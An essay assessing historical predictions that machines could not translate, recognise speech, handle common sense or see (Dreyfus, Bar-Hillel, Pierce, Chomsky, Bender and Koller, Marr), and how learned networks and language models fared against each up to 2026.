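A branch of mathematics is decidable if a mechanical procedure can settle every question in it, and undecidable otherwise. Dreyfus expected digital computers to do well in Areas I and III, but to make little progress in Area IV and none in Area II.

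| Entry | Dreyfus's verdict in 1965 | Position in December 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating natural language (II) | Intractable | Learned networks translate everyday text between major languages, and people rely on them daily | Refuted |
| Varied and distorted patterns (II) | Intractable | Ordinary phones recognise their owners' faces from different angles and in different light | Refuted |
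| Ill-structured problems (II) | Intractable | Language models turn loosely worded requests into working software, but no agreed test covers the whole class | Refuted for some problems, unscored for the class |
| Chess and go (IV) | Possible only to a small extent | Programs beat the best human players at both | Refuted |
| Proofs in undecidable mathematics (IV) | Possible only to a small extent | AI systems have proved major theorems that had defeated mathematicians | Refuted |

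All of these systems run on digital computers, so Dreyfus was wrong when he wrote in a footnote that machines able to do the Area II tasks "could not be digital computers".

Dreyfus was right that explicit rules would not be enough for Area II. The programs that now recognise faces in bad light and translate newspapers learned from examples. His table came close to describing this method, since it lists learning from clear examples as the way people acquire these skills. His record on Area IV is more mixed. Programmers reached the top in chess mainly with search and hand-written rules of thumb, which he had expected to fail, but they needed learned networks to do the same in go.

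### Shannon's suggestion, and two verdicts on Dreyfus

Dreyfus thought one person, Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had understood the problem. He quoted Shannon, who had suggested that translation and pattern recognition might need a new type of computer. Its "single components do not carry out simple, easily described functions", and it would naturally operate in terms of "patterns, concepts, and vague similarities".

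This is a fair description of a neural network. A single weight in a trained network usually has no function that anyone could describe, and the network responds to new cases according to their similarity to old ones. Shannon and Dreyfus both expected such a thing to be a new kind of machine, but it turned out to be a kind of program. The digital computer running it still multiplies and adds numbers in definite steps, but those steps are not rules about rooks or verbs. Dreyfus had confused a computer's basic operations, which must be exact, with the task it performs, which need not be made of exact rules.

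Papert similarly complained that Dreyfus treated the failure of one method as proof that no method could work. In Papert's account, if searching a long list item by item took too long, Dreyfus concluded that no digital computer could find the item in time, without considering that the list could be organised differently. Papert also objected to using reports of what thinking feels like as evidence about machines. He noted that the blue sky looks smooth to us even though the retina that registers it is a mosaic of separate cells.

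Dreyfus had also ignored the size of computers. Papert asked whether a computer with a thousand or a million times the capacity might do better, and wrote that Dreyfus recognised no number between "twenty" and "enormous". Computer capacity has since grown much more than a millionfold, and the learned systems that do Area II tasks could not have run on any computer available in 1965.

Papert was less convincing when he denied that the field had stalled. He could point to a chess program that had beaten Dreyfus, but he had nothing similar for translation or common sense, and the methods of the day did not get much further in either. His reply showed that Dreyfus had not proved there was a limit, without showing that those methods would make much more progress.

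Armstrong and colleagues compared Dreyfus's 1965 paper with what happened afterwards and were kinder to him than Papert had been. They called his predictions astoundingly prescient for 1965 and thought he was often right for the right reasons, especially about ambiguity, context and the field's habit of promising too much after an early success. They were more impressed because he had no background in AI. They thought his mistake was pushing his claims too far. He wrote that the boundary was near, and he did not foresee that researchers would invent new methods. Dreyfus later said he had never called AI's achievements impossible, but Armstrong and colleagues judged him by what he wrote in 1965.

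Dreyfus deserves some credit for being right for a few decades, because he did not predict failure every time. He expected programs to succeed in two of his four areas, and they did. His table was a bad guide to what computers could do, but for about twenty-five years it accurately predicted what explicit programming could do.

### Cyc

The best test of whether people can write common sense down is Cyc, a project that the American AI researcher Douglas Lenat started in 1984. He aimed to enter by hand the knowledge that writers assume their readers already have, most of which encyclopedias leave out. Such knowledge includes, for instance, the fact that when the president is in Washington, his left foot is there too.

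Dreyfus (1992), in *What Computers Still Can't Do*, examined the Cyc project at about its halfway point. Lenat had planned to spend ten years building a collection of facts 10,000 to 100,000 times the size of a typical expert system, a program that applies a specialist's rules in one narrow field. He hoped Cyc could then learn the rest by reading books and articles, and he put its chance of success at 60 percent.

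Lenat knew that readers rely on knowledge the text doesn't state. In "Mary saw a dog in the window. She wanted it", the word "it" means the dog. If the second sentence were "She pressed her nose up against it", the same word would mean the window. Dreyfus argued that we get this right by imagining ourselves in Mary's place, not by consulting facts about dogs and glass. He also doubted that Lenat's program, Cyc, could find the right fact, because a program with more facts must search longer, whereas people who know more about a subject usually find what is relevant faster. Lenat proposed adding knowledge about which knowledge to use, but Dreyfus replied that this would give the program more to search through.

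Another difficulty was that the rules had exceptions. In *Lecture by Professor Hubert Dreyfus Presented at UH 1/27/98*, Dreyfus (1998) discussed a children's story in which Janet thinks of giving Jack a kite for his birthday. Jack already has a kite, so he will make her take it back. Any four-year-old knows that "it" means the new kite. A rule that people don't want two of the same thing could help a machine work this out, but the rule is false for marbles, biscuits and dollar bills. Those exceptions have exceptions too, such as a child who already has too many marbles.

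Lenat worked on Cyc for almost four decades, until his death in 2023. By then its knowledge base contained tens of millions of hand-entered statements. The company that took over the project found some paying customers, but Cyc never became able to learn on its own by reading. Today's language models easily answer the question about the kite without anyone having given them a rule about presents.

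Dreyfus's forecast for Cyc was right. One long failure does not prove that the job is impossible, and a defender could say that Lenat needed more money or a better design. But Lenat had far more time than he had asked for, and the method that did produce a machine able to discuss birthday presents did not use his list.

### What Dreyfus made of networks

By 1992 many researchers had moved to neural networks. Dreyfus welcomed the change, and in doing so he in effect abandoned premise 2. The networks undermined what he saw as the basic mistake of the older approach, the belief that acting intelligently in a field requires a theory of it. His main example was NETtalk, a network that learned to read English text aloud from examples of correct pronunciation. Researchers looked inside several trained versions that had started from different random weights and found no consistent set of features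 that could count as a theory of pronunciation.

Hubert Dreyfus still did not expect networks to succeed. He wrote that the approach was probably "getting its deserved chance to fail", because nobody knew how to make a network generalise as people do. He told a story about an army project that trained a network to spot tanks among trees. The network did well until someone tried it on new photographs. All the training pictures with tanks had been taken on a sunny day and all those without on a cloudy one, so the network had learned to detect shadows. Dreyfus and his brother Stuart called the story a legend in their paper *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do* (1992), but the problem it illustrates is real. Any set of examples fits many rules, and a network may learn one that its trainers never thought of.

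The brothers concluded that a network would share our sense of what counts as a reasonable generalisation only if it also shared the brain's size, architecture, initial connections and socialisation. This was a new form of the old claim, in which builders had to understand the brain's design instead of the rules for the task. Most of the brothers' conclusion has proved wrong. Language models have a very different architecture from the brain's and start with random weights, yet they generalise well enough to translate sentences that nobody has written before. One could argue that training on an enormous amount of human writing is a kind of socialisation, and that the brothers were right about that condition.

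Dreyfus had more hope for reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and receives a signal for how well they turned out. He described a backgammon program that had reached the level of a good tournament player by playing hundreds of thousands of games against itself, without any expert's advice. He thought that to go further, such programs would need to handle situations unlike any in their training and determine for themselves what was relevant. Neither seemed achievable with what was then known. Researchers have since made great progress on both, mostly by trying larger networks and more training, though they still lack a full theory of why networks generalise as well as they do.

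Dreyfus and Dreyfus made another point that has lasted better. Two networks can agree on every training example and still respond quite differently to a new one, so they wrote that there is little reason to trust any particular network on new cases. This is a claim about safety, and the success of networks at translation or backgammon does not refute it.

### The economists and the driver

Economists used Polanyi's idea to predict which jobs computers would replace. Susskind's *Re-Thinking the Capabilities of Technology in Economics* (2018) traces this work to a 2003 paper by David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane. They argued that computers replace workers in "routine" tasks, meaning tasks a machine can do by following explicit rules. They thought that tasks that rely on tacit knowledge, such as driving, legal writing and medical diagnosis, were safe.

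Levy and Murnane returned to driving in their 2004 book *The New Division of Labor*. They found it hard to imagine anyone discovering the rules for turning left across oncoming traffic, because the driver has to take in so much at once. Autor, an economist who does not object to AI, later called the general problem "Polanyi's paradox". In 2014 he wrote that a programmer must "first fully understand the sequence of steps" in a task before a computer can do it. This is almost exactly the argument that we cannot build what we do not understand.

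Susskind lists several tasks that were automated shortly after this research described them as out of reach. One is waiting at tables, which Autor and a colleague named in 2013. Later that year two American restaurant chains announced that they were installing 100,000 tablets on which customers could order and pay. But the tablets didn't do what a waiter does, because the restaurants had rearranged the work so that customers did part of it. Identifying a bird from a glimpse is a better example. Autor named it in 2015, and an app that could identify birds from photographs came out the same year, though a photograph is easier to study than a bird seen briefly.

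Autor explained such cases by saying that learning machines infer the rules that people follow without knowing it. Susskind disagrees. Researchers at Stanford trained a system on 129,450 past cases to judge whether a mark on the skin was cancerous, and it did as well as dermatologists. Susskind sees no reason to think it uses the dermatologists' hidden rules, because it may have found others. He is right that it doesn't need theirs, but we would have to understand the system to know whether it has them anyway, and its good performance isn't enough to show that. On either account, the builders did not have to know the rules.

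Susskind proposes that economists ask instead whether a task is "routinisable", meaning that a machine could do it by following some routine, whether or not people follow the same one. This avoids the mistake, but it predicts much less. With Polanyi's test we can at least get an answer in advance, by asking a driver to explain driving and seeing how far they get, but often the only way to learn whether a task is routinisable is to try to build the machine.

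Automating driving took longer than Susskind's list suggests. He notes that a kind of driverless car appeared in 2005, two years after the economists' paper, but adds that those early cars had little autonomy. Waymo, a sister company of Google, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. By 2026 its driverless cars were carrying paying passengers in several American cities and turning left across traffic. They still keep to areas the company has mapped in detail, and staff can advise a car remotely when it gets stuck.

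Anyone who took the left turn as a sign that driverless cars were many years off was therefore right. But engineers eventually built the cars without discovering the rules that drivers follow, and drivers still can't say exactly how they judge a gap in the traffic. The engineers wrote some parts of the system by hand, such as the limits set by traffic law, and trained networks on huge amounts of recorded driving for much of the rest.

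## Language: the claim that grammar and meaning must be understood first

The first builders of translation machines could program the many rules of grammar that linguists had written down, whereas drivers cannot state the rules they follow. In New York in January 1954, IBM and Georgetown University demonstrated a Russian-English system with just 250 words and six grammar rules. According to Hutchins's *The first public demonstration of machine translation*, the event raised hopes of high-quality automatic translation in the near future. Some critics of these hopes worked on language machines themselves and thought that grammar rules left out something essential.

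### The box in the pen

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a philosopher at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, had helped to start the field of machine translation. In *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (1960), he recalled that in June 1952 he was probably the only person in the world working on it more than half-time. In the same paper, he claimed to have an almost complete proof that fully automatic translation to the standard of an average qualified translator was unattainable, "not only in the near future but altogether".

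Bar-Hillel's proof, in the appendix *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960), uses a very short story. A boy called John is happy to find his lost toy box. The story includes the sentence "The box was in the pen." A "pen" can be a writing tool or an enclosure where small children play, and a translator into French has to choose between these meanings because French has a different word for each. Readers choose the playpen without thinking. Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would enable a computer to do the same.

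Grammar does not show which meaning of "pen" is intended, because the word is a noun in the same position either way. Looking at which words tend to occur together does not help either. Bar-Hillel compared "The pen was in the inkstand" with "The inkstand was in the pen". Both sentences contain the same words, so a program that relies only on which words occur together will choose the same meaning of "pen" in both and get one wrong. Readers get both right because they know roughly how big these things are.

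His colleagues suggested giving the machine this knowledge. Bar-Hillel replied that it would need a universal encyclopedia, which he called "utterly chimerical". People know infinitely many facts, in a sense. If you know a room has eight chairs, you also know it has more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on. You work these facts out when you need them, and nobody had a serious proposal for making a machine do that.

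Bar-Hillel was right that a machine needs knowledge about the world to translate the sentence. But its builders must understand that knowledge only if they have to put it in themselves. He came close to seeing that a machine might learn it instead when he wrote in his survey that machines unable to learn, "in a sophisticated sense of this word", would never consistently translate well. Nobody has built a counterexample to that claim. But Bar-Hillel (1962) dropped the condition about learning and wrote that fully automatic translation, even of scientific texts, "will never approach that of qualified human translators".

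The linguist and philosopher Margaret Masterman (1959) had already replied to the example. She lowered the target to "reasonably idiomatic" translation and proposed finding and handling what Bar-Hillel's awkward sentences had in common, though somebody would still have to work out that pattern.

### Pierce's typewriter

John Pierce, an engineer and research director at Bell Labs, made a similar argument about speech in a 1969 letter to the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America*, "Whither Speech Recognition?" He wrote that a machine that would type whatever anyone said to it was "simply impossible unless the typewriter has an intelligence and a knowledge of language" comparable to a native speaker's. At the time, a good program could recognise about 100 words and got 5 percent of them wrong.

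Pierce's reason was that people do not hear every sound in a conversation, but know roughly what it is about and guess the rest. Furui (2015), in a Japanese article also called *Whither Speech Recognition?*, summarises Pierce's example of a noisy train, on which native English speakers can follow a conversation that a foreigner fluent in English cannot. Furui adds that Pierce's letter led Bell Labs to stop its speech recognition work for several years. Twenty years after the letter, the Bell Labs paper *Implications of an Early Experiment in Speech Understanding* (1989) still called transcription "arguably impossible to achieve without some ability to understand the message".

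Frederick Jelinek, an information theorist who began leading IBM's speech group in 1972, agreed that a recogniser has to guess, and he found a way to do it by counting. For a recorded sound A, his method looks for the sequence of words W that makes this product as large as possible:

P(W) × P(A given W)

P(W) is the probability that someone would say the words W, and P(A given W) is the probability that those words would produce the sound A. Suppose a recording fits "wreck a nice beach" slightly better than "recognise speech", with probabilities of 0.03 and 0.02, but "recognise speech" is fifty times as common, at 0.00005 against 0.000001. Multiplying the two probabilities gives 0.00000003 for "wreck a nice beach" and 0.000001 for "recognise speech". The second product is about 33 times larger, so the machine types "recognise speech".

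To estimate P(W), Jelinek's group counted how often each word followed each pair of words in a large collection of text. They represented the sounds with hidden Markov models, which treat each speech sound as a chain of steps and assign probabilities to what each step sounds like and how long it lasts. An automatic procedure adjusted those probabilities to fit recordings. The system used little linguistic theory beyond a list of speech sounds and a pronouncing dictionary. It had no grammar in the linguist's sense and no account of meaning. Jelinek supposedly joked that the recogniser improved every time he fired a linguist, though versions of the joke differ.

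Progress was slow. *Speech Trends and Predictions, or Do We Need Text?* (Price, 1998) described remarkable improvement over ten years but found machines still significantly worse than people, especially in noise. Neural networks then replaced most of the hand-designed parts. In 2016, Microsoft researchers reported a system that got just under 6 percent of words wrong on recorded telephone conversations, about the same as professional transcribers, though it could not have answered a simple question about what the callers had said.

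Pierce's impossibility claim was therefore wrong. He was right that sound alone is not enough and that the wait would be long, but he overestimated how much intelligence guessing the rest required.

### Translation without a grammar

In the late 1980s, Jelinek's colleagues at IBM applied the same formula to translation. They treated a French sentence as a garbled version of an English one and looked for the most likely original. They estimated the probabilities from the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which exist in both languages. Their early models contained assumptions about how the words of one sentence might correspond to the words of the other, but no grammar of either language.

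Bar-Hillel had warned against this in his 1960 survey, writing "never let the machine make decisions by itself on purely frequential reasons". The statistical systems were useful but rough. They mostly chose words based on short phrases, which contain little information about the sizes of boxes and pens.

Neural translation systems followed in 2014, and Google switched its main languages to a neural system in 2016. Unlike the statistical systems, these networks work from the whole sentence. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was introduced in 2017 as a translation network. Developers then trained transformers to predict the next piece of text, first on billions of words and later on trillions. A network that has to continue "The inkstand was in the" will predict better if its weights somehow reflect the sizes of things. Training on enough text therefore supplied much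 of the knowledge that Bar-Hillel wanted from an encyclopedia, without anyone writing one.

Current language models translate his story correctly and match qualified translators on much ordinary prose between major languages, which refutes his unconditional claim. Professional translators still check legal and literary work, and machines remain weaker in languages with little written text, but he did not limit his claim to these cases.

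The builders did use some ideas about language. One, which linguists were discussing in the 1950s, was that the words around a word show what it means. Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald, who study language with computational models, credit this tradition in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026). They write that someone who worked on word statistics or neural networks in the 1980s could fairly say "I knew it could work", and that a follower of Noam Chomsky could not say so as easily. But the idea was a hunch about where to look for meaning, and it did not explain how people understand a sentence.

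Bar-Hillel also made a safety claim, which has held up better. He objected to systems that would always print one smooth translation and be right about 95 percent of the time. Readers would have few clues to the mistakes and might act on the wrong translations. He called such output low quality "in a misleading and soothing disguise", and preferred a machine that showed an editor several possible renderings. Neural systems make fewer mistakes than he feared, but their mistakes are usually fluent, and someone who can't read the original is unlikely to spot them.

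### The Winograd schemas

In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test made of sentences like Bar-Hillel's. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", "it" refers to the trophy. If "big" becomes "small", "it" refers to the suitcase. Levesque named these pairs Winograd schemas after Terry Winograd, who had published one in 1972. Grammar cannot settle what "it" refers to, since only one word differs. Levesque and his co-authors hoped that a large collection of English text would not help much either, and that a machine would have to reason about trophies and suitcases.

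They tried to exclude questions that a program could answer from word associations alone. For example, "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant" makes a bad question, since pills are never pregnant. In a 2016 contest, the best program answered 58 percent of a set of such pronoun questions correctly, compared with a little under half for guessing. The organisers had offered $25,000 for a score of about 90 percent.

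Large collections of text helped a great deal. Researchers replaced the pronoun with each candidate and used a language model to calculate which sentence was more probable, the one in which the trophy is too big or the one in which the suitcase is. In 2018, researchers at Google got 64 percent of a standard set of 273 questions right this way. OpenAI's GPT-2 reached 71 percent in 2019. Later that year, researchers at the Allen Institute for AI took an existing language model, trained it further on about 40,000 new questions of the same type that they had paid people to write, and got 90 percent, a little below what people score.

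In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022), several researchers, including two of Levesque's original co-authors, accepted that machines had passed the test but denied that passing showed common sense. They had some evidence for this, since a number of the questions turned out to be answerable by association, and the models of 2019 failed at other things that any child can do. Later models do much better at those things too. But Levesque had chosen the test in advance because he thought it would be hard to pass without thinking. Anyone who agreed with him in 2011 now has to accept either that the models do something like thinking or that they were wrong about what the test required.

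### Chomsky's sentences

Chomsky's objection concerned grammar. In his 1957 book *Syntactic Structures* he compared "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" with the same words in reverse order, "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless". Both are nonsense, but English speakers recognise only the first as grammatical. He argued that since presumably nobody had ever said either, any statistical model would rule out both on identical grounds, and he concluded that grammar is not a matter of probability. In 1969 he called the notion of the probability of a sentence, which is what Jelinek's P(W) stands for, "an entirely useless one".

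The argument works against a program that only counts sequences it has seen, but not against one that generalises. In 2000 the computer scientist Fernando Pereira trained a small model on newspaper text. The model learned to sort words into classes according to which words they tended to appear beside, so it could give sensible probabilities to pairs it had never seen. It gave Chomsky's grammatical sentence a probability about 200,000 times that of the reversed one.

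Futrell and Mahowald think many linguists still rely on the 1957 argument when they dismiss language models as mere statistics over strings of words. They compare this to citing the Wright brothers' early flights as proof that jets cannot cross the Atlantic. They add that children learn language from sound, yet nobody concludes that people can represent only patterns of sound.

Chomsky mainly wanted to explain language, and he did not much care whether engineers could imitate it. In *Chomsky Contra Darwin*, Dennett describes a 1978 debate in which Chomsky attacked Roger Schank's programs for understanding stories. Under pressure, Chomsky conceded that human understanding might be the work of hundreds or thousands of makeshift gadgets, but said that psychology would not be "interesting" in that case. Marvin Minsky, an AI researcher at MIT, replied that it might be interesting in the way engineering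 is.

### The poverty of the stimulus

Chomsky's best-known argument about learning is called the poverty of the stimulus. It runs:

1. Children reliably acquire the grammar of their language, including rules they have had little chance to observe.
2. The sentences they hear fit infinitely many grammars, and children can't count on anyone to tell them which sentences are wrong.
3. A learner without built-in constraints on grammar could not reliably pick the right one from such evidence.
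4. So children are born with constraints on what a grammar can be.

Chomsky called these constraints Universal Grammar and held that they are specific to language.

The usual example is how English forms questions. "The man is happy" becomes "Is the man happy?" Simple questions like this fit both a rule that moves the first "is" to the front and a rule that moves the "is" of the main clause. The two rules give different results for "The man who is tall is happy." Moving the first "is" produces "Is the man who tall is happy?", a mistake that children hardly ever make. They move the "is" of the main clause, which means they treat the sentence as phrases inside phrases and not as a row of words. Chomsky thought a child might hardly ever hear the longer questions that show which rule is correct.

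Few people dispute premise 1. Researchers disagree about premise 2 because nobody is sure how often children hear the telling examples, or how much they can infer from what people never say. Even if premise 3 is true, it implies only that learners need some constraints, which might not be specific to language.

This argument is about children. It applies to machines only if one adds that engineers would need to discover Universal Grammar and build it in. That version is refuted, because language models produce grammatical English and nobody gave them a grammar. However, they learn from trillions of words, while *Anything Goes?* (Yang, Aoyama et al., 2025) puts a child's exposure at about 10 million words over the first two to five years. Because the models need a hundred thousand times as much evidence, their success does not refute premise 3 as Chomsky meant it.

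### Training on a child's share of words

The BabyLM Challenge, held annually since 2023, tests how much a network can learn from a more realistic amount of text. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) gives the limits for the standard tracks as 10 million and 100 million words. A track for English, Dutch and Chinese was added in 2026. Most of the tests use pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical point, such as "The keys are here" and "The keys is here". The score is how often the network gives the correct sentence a higher probability. The 2026 tests also include the Winograd schemas, which *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) lists among the standard tasks.

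Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, compared the best entries and several related studies. They found that networks trained on child-sized amounts of text generally do not reach human level on grammar. Training on the kind of speech children hear helped in some cases but not others.

The contests also showed that "child-sized" is a generous description. Many entries read the same text up to ten times, so a network limited to 100 million words of text may process a billion in total. Speech to children made up only about 10 percent of the words the second contest's winner trained on, and the 2025 winner in the smaller track used none. On the other hand, children can see, point, and get answers, while these networks had only text.

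The results on question formation are mixed. In 2023, Aditya Yedetore and colleagues trained two kinds of network on transcripts of conversations with children, and both generalised more in line with the wrong rule, which moves the first "is". Futrell and Mahowald cite a 2025 experiment in which Kabir Ahuja and colleagues reused artificial sentences from an earlier study. The networks in the earlier study had also learned the wrong rule, but the new ones, trained with a more realistic objective, learned the right one. So premise 3 may be false even for small amounts of data, but nobody has yet trained a network to a child's level on the evidence a child gets.

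### Whether the models explain anything

Once language models worked, linguists debated whether they explain human language. In *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language* (2023), the psychologist Steven Piantadosi argued that the models learn syntax without innate grammar and should count as serious theories of language.

The linguist Roni Katzir replied that language models are poor theories of human language. *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (Ziv, Lan and Chemla, 2025) summarises two objections that he later made with Danny Fox. The first is that people distinguish an ungrammatical sentence from an unlikely one, while a language model has only probabilities. The second is that people's knowledge of grammar goes beyond the sentences they can easily process. We lose track of a sentence with too many clauses inside one another, but with time and a pencil we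 can see that it is grammatical.

Futrell and Mahowald take a middle position. They say that language models do not replace linguistic theories, and that linguists still have the best account of which sentences people accept. But researchers have found representations of phrases within phrases in the models, and some of these representations work across several languages. Futrell and Mahowald conclude that innate biases may well exist but can be much softer and more general than Chomsky's followers assumed.

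Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull made a more testable objection in the *New York Times* in March 2023. They wrote that programs like ChatGPT learn "humanly possible and humanly impossible languages with equal facility". If so, the models' success with English does little to explain why people learn languages like English.

### Impossible languages

Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission*, tested the claim by making impossible languages out of English. They changed every sentence in the 100-million-word BabyLM text according to a rule. Some rules shuffled the words, either at random or in a fixed order that depended on the sentence's length. Others reversed all or part of the sentence. Another replaced the ending that shows whether a verb is singular or plural with a marker four words later, because linguists think no human language has a rule that requires counting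 words like this. The researchers trained a small GPT-2 network from scratch five times on each language.

They measured the results by perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words a network is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. Ordinary English always had the lowest perplexity. The random shuffle had the highest, followed by the fixed shuffles, while the reversed and counting languages came much closer to English. In a finer test, the networks learned where the delayed verb marker belonged, but less well than when it came right after the verb.

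Bowers and Mitchell (2025) were not persuaded. In *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, they argued that any learner would find a random shuffle hard because it has no word order to learn, and that a shuffle that changes with sentence length amounts to many different languages at once. They thought the important result was that networks learned several other impossible languages almost as easily as English.

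Repeating the experiment in other languages has not settled the matter. Yang and colleagues tested 12 languages and found the real language easier to learn than all its altered versions in every case but Italian, where one altered version was very slightly easier. But some altered versions of English were easier than real Russian, Turkish or Arabic. Ziv and colleagues tried six alterations in each of nine languages, and the real language was easier in only 28 of the 54 comparisons, about what chance would give. They had split the text into words differently and changed some training settings, and they acknowledged that such choices could change the results. If so, the method is an unreliable way to measure which languages a network learns easily.

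Model size also matters. *Scaling Makes It Possible* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-2 with much larger models. The table shows how much higher perplexity was on each altered language than on its ordinary counterpart.

| Alteration | GPT-2 (0.1 billion weights) | Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | Qwen2.5 (14 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the sentence reversed | 9.9% | 6.9% | 2.9% |
| Verb marker four words late | 32.9% | 13.2% | 1.2% |
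| Every other word first, then the rest | 30.3% | 15.0% | 10.1% |
| Fixed shuffle | 58.3% | 36.6% | 17.0% |
| Random shuffle | 83.9% | 91.8% | 39.3% |

For every alteration with a rule to learn, the gap was smaller in the larger models. For the random shuffle, however, the gap grew with size among the Qwen models, from 33.6 percent in the smallest to 39.3 percent in the largest. This suggests that larger models are better at finding a rule where there is one. But Jia and colleagues gave the large models extra training on the altered text after the models had learned ordinary language, so the models may have learned to unscramble English, which is easier than learning a strange language from nothing.

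Chomsky and his co-authors overstated their case when they wrote "equal facility", since small networks trained from scratch often do find real languages easier. They were closer to the truth about reversals and counting rules, where the differences are small and shrink further in large models. It is less clear that people are so different from the models. Futrell and Mahowald cite a 2003 experiment in which volunteers learned an impossible version of Italian about as quickly and accurately as real Italian. Ziv and colleagues cite the same experiment for its finding that the volunteers used different parts of the brain for the two.

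Engineers do not need to answer these questions to build a machine that writes English. A machine that could learn both English and reversed English would still write English, even though it would be a poor model of how a child learns language.

### The octopus

In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that "a system trained only on form has a priori no way to learn meaning". They used "form" for the written marks and "meaning" for the link between those marks and what a speaker intends to communicate.

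Bender and Koller asked readers to imagine two English speakers stranded on separate islands, who send each other messages by undersea cable. A very clever octopus that has never seen the islands taps the cable and becomes extremely good at predicting how one islander will reply to the other. One day it cuts the cable and takes that islander's place. It handles small talk well. When the other islander describes a coconut catapult she has built, the octopus sends a vague compliment, and she supplies the meaning herself. Then a bear attacks her, and she asks how to defend herself with only some sticks. Bender and Koller thought the octopus would be no use, because it cannot connect "bear" or "stick" with anything. They put a similar plea to GPT-2, and its replies were useless.

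Language models now give sensible advice about bears and sticks, and GPT-3 could already do so when OpenAI released it, the same year as Bender and Koller's paper. Their defenders can reply that the octopus had read only two people's messages, while GPT-3 had read a good part of the internet, including plenty about bears. This is a fair point about the octopus, but Bender and Koller were writing about language models, and they said that no amount of text would be enough. Defenders can also say that today's models learn from pictures and people's ratings as well as text, but GPT-3 as first released learned only from text.

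The other reply is that the models still do not really understand. In *Large language models have learned to use language* (2025), the psychologist Gary Lupyan quotes a 2025 statement by Bender and Alex Hanna that the models "only manipulate the form of language", with no understanding or intention to communicate. Lupyan answers that the models have learned to use language, and that judging them by one theory of what language is would be unscientific.

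Bar-Hillel and Pierce cannot use this reply, because both named tasks that machines now do. Bar-Hillel claimed that no program would pick the right meaning of "pen", and Pierce claimed that no machine would transcribe speech without a native speaker's intelligence. A defender who adds that the machine must also understand the sentence is making a different claim, like Searle's about the computer that converses in Chinese.

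Bender and Koller's case is different because they wrote about understanding from the start. Their prediction about behaviour has been refuted, but their claim about what the models lack hasn't been scored as right or wrong, because nobody has proposed a test that both sides would accept for whether a machine means what it writes.

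## Vision: the claim that seeing must be analysed first

The builders of translation machines could start from grammars that linguists had written, but nobody had written anything similar for seeing, and at first hardly anyone thought it necessary. In *The Summer Vision Project*, written two years before his reply to Dreyfus, Papert (1966) assigned MIT's summer workers to build "a significant part of a visual system".

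Their programs would divide a camera picture into likely objects, likely background and "chaos", then describe each region, and finally name the objects. The target for July was a scene of non-overlapping balls, bricks and cylinders against a plain background. In August the workers would move on to cigarette packets and batteries, then to tools and cups.

The plan relied on explicit programming. A program would compare the regions it found with geometric patterns and apply a rule whenever one matched. For example, a cylinder seen at an angle shows an end with a smooth convex outline and a side with two parallel straight edges joined by an outward curve and an inward one.

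The summer did not produce a machine that could see. Leslie Lamport, who later became a famous computer scientist, was assigned to track which parts of the picture the programs had examined. In a note on his write-up, *Summer Vision Programs*, he says that he does not remember the document and that it is "of no technical interest".

The project became a favourite example of how badly the pioneers of AI underestimated vision. This is a little unfair, since Papert had promised only part of a visual system and had started with toy objects. But the neuroscientist Marr (1982) supported the general point in *The Philosophy and the Approach*, writing that "in the 1960s almost no one realized that machine vision was difficult". People see so easily that they don't notice the problem. Even finding the edges of objects turned out to be hard, because a real edge may produce no change of brightness in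 the picture, while shadows and textures produce many changes that are not edges.

Marr concluded that people had to work out what rules for seeing were supposed to achieve before writing them. Another possible lesson was that they should stop writing such rules.

### Marr's levels

Marr first studied the brain. He moved to MIT's AI laboratory in the 1970s because researchers had learned what single brain cells respond to but still did not know how to program a machine to see. He argued that we have to understand an information-processing machine at three levels, which he explained using a supermarket cash register.

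Marr called the top level the computational theory. It describes what the machine computes and why. A cash register adds because buying nothing should cost nothing, the order of the goods should not affect the bill, paying for two piles separately should cost the same as paying for them together, and returning an item should cancel its price. Marr pointed out that these conditions define addition. The middle level is the procedure, such as writing numbers in ordinary digits, adding from the right and carrying. The bottom level is the hardware that carries out the procedure, which could be a cash register's transistors or a child with a pencil.

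Marr thought the top level mattered most. He wrote that studying only neurons to understand perception is like studying only feathers to understand how birds fly: "It just cannot be done." Someone who knows aerodynamics can see why feathers and wings have the shapes they do.

This is a better version of the understanding-first argument than Lanier's, because it doesn't require builders to know how the brain works. In the dialogue that closes *Vision* (1982), Marr noted that a bird and a Boeing 747 stay up for the same aerodynamic reason, though they have little else in common. He wanted builders to know what seeing consists of, which is the loose reading of premise 2. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Marr (1977) had already written that nobody can devise a procedure before knowing exactly what it is supposed to do.

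In that article he also allowed for exceptions, problems that might have no clean theory because many processes act at once and their interaction "is its own simplest description". He suggested protein folding and separating an object from its background as examples. But he assumed that people would have to sort out the many facts and techniques involved, one by one.

Marr broke seeing into stages. The primal sketch records edges, blobs and other patterns of brightness in the picture. The 2½-D sketch records how far away each visible surface is and which way it faces. The 3-D model describes an object's shape in a way that doesn't depend on where the viewer stands. Marr thought he and his colleagues probably understood 20 to 25 percent of the process.

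The programme did best on geometry. Svetlana Lazebnik's lecture *Computer vision* credits the 1970s with defining several problems of this kind, including stereo vision, which means judging distance from two views. If two parallel cameras are a distance B apart and a point appears d pixels further left in one picture than in the other, its distance is

Z = f × B / d

where f is the focal length in pixels. With f = 1,000, cameras 10 centimetres apart and a shift of 20 pixels, the point is 5 metres away. Engineers worked out this theory and then built depth cameras and mapping systems with it, just as Marr recommended.

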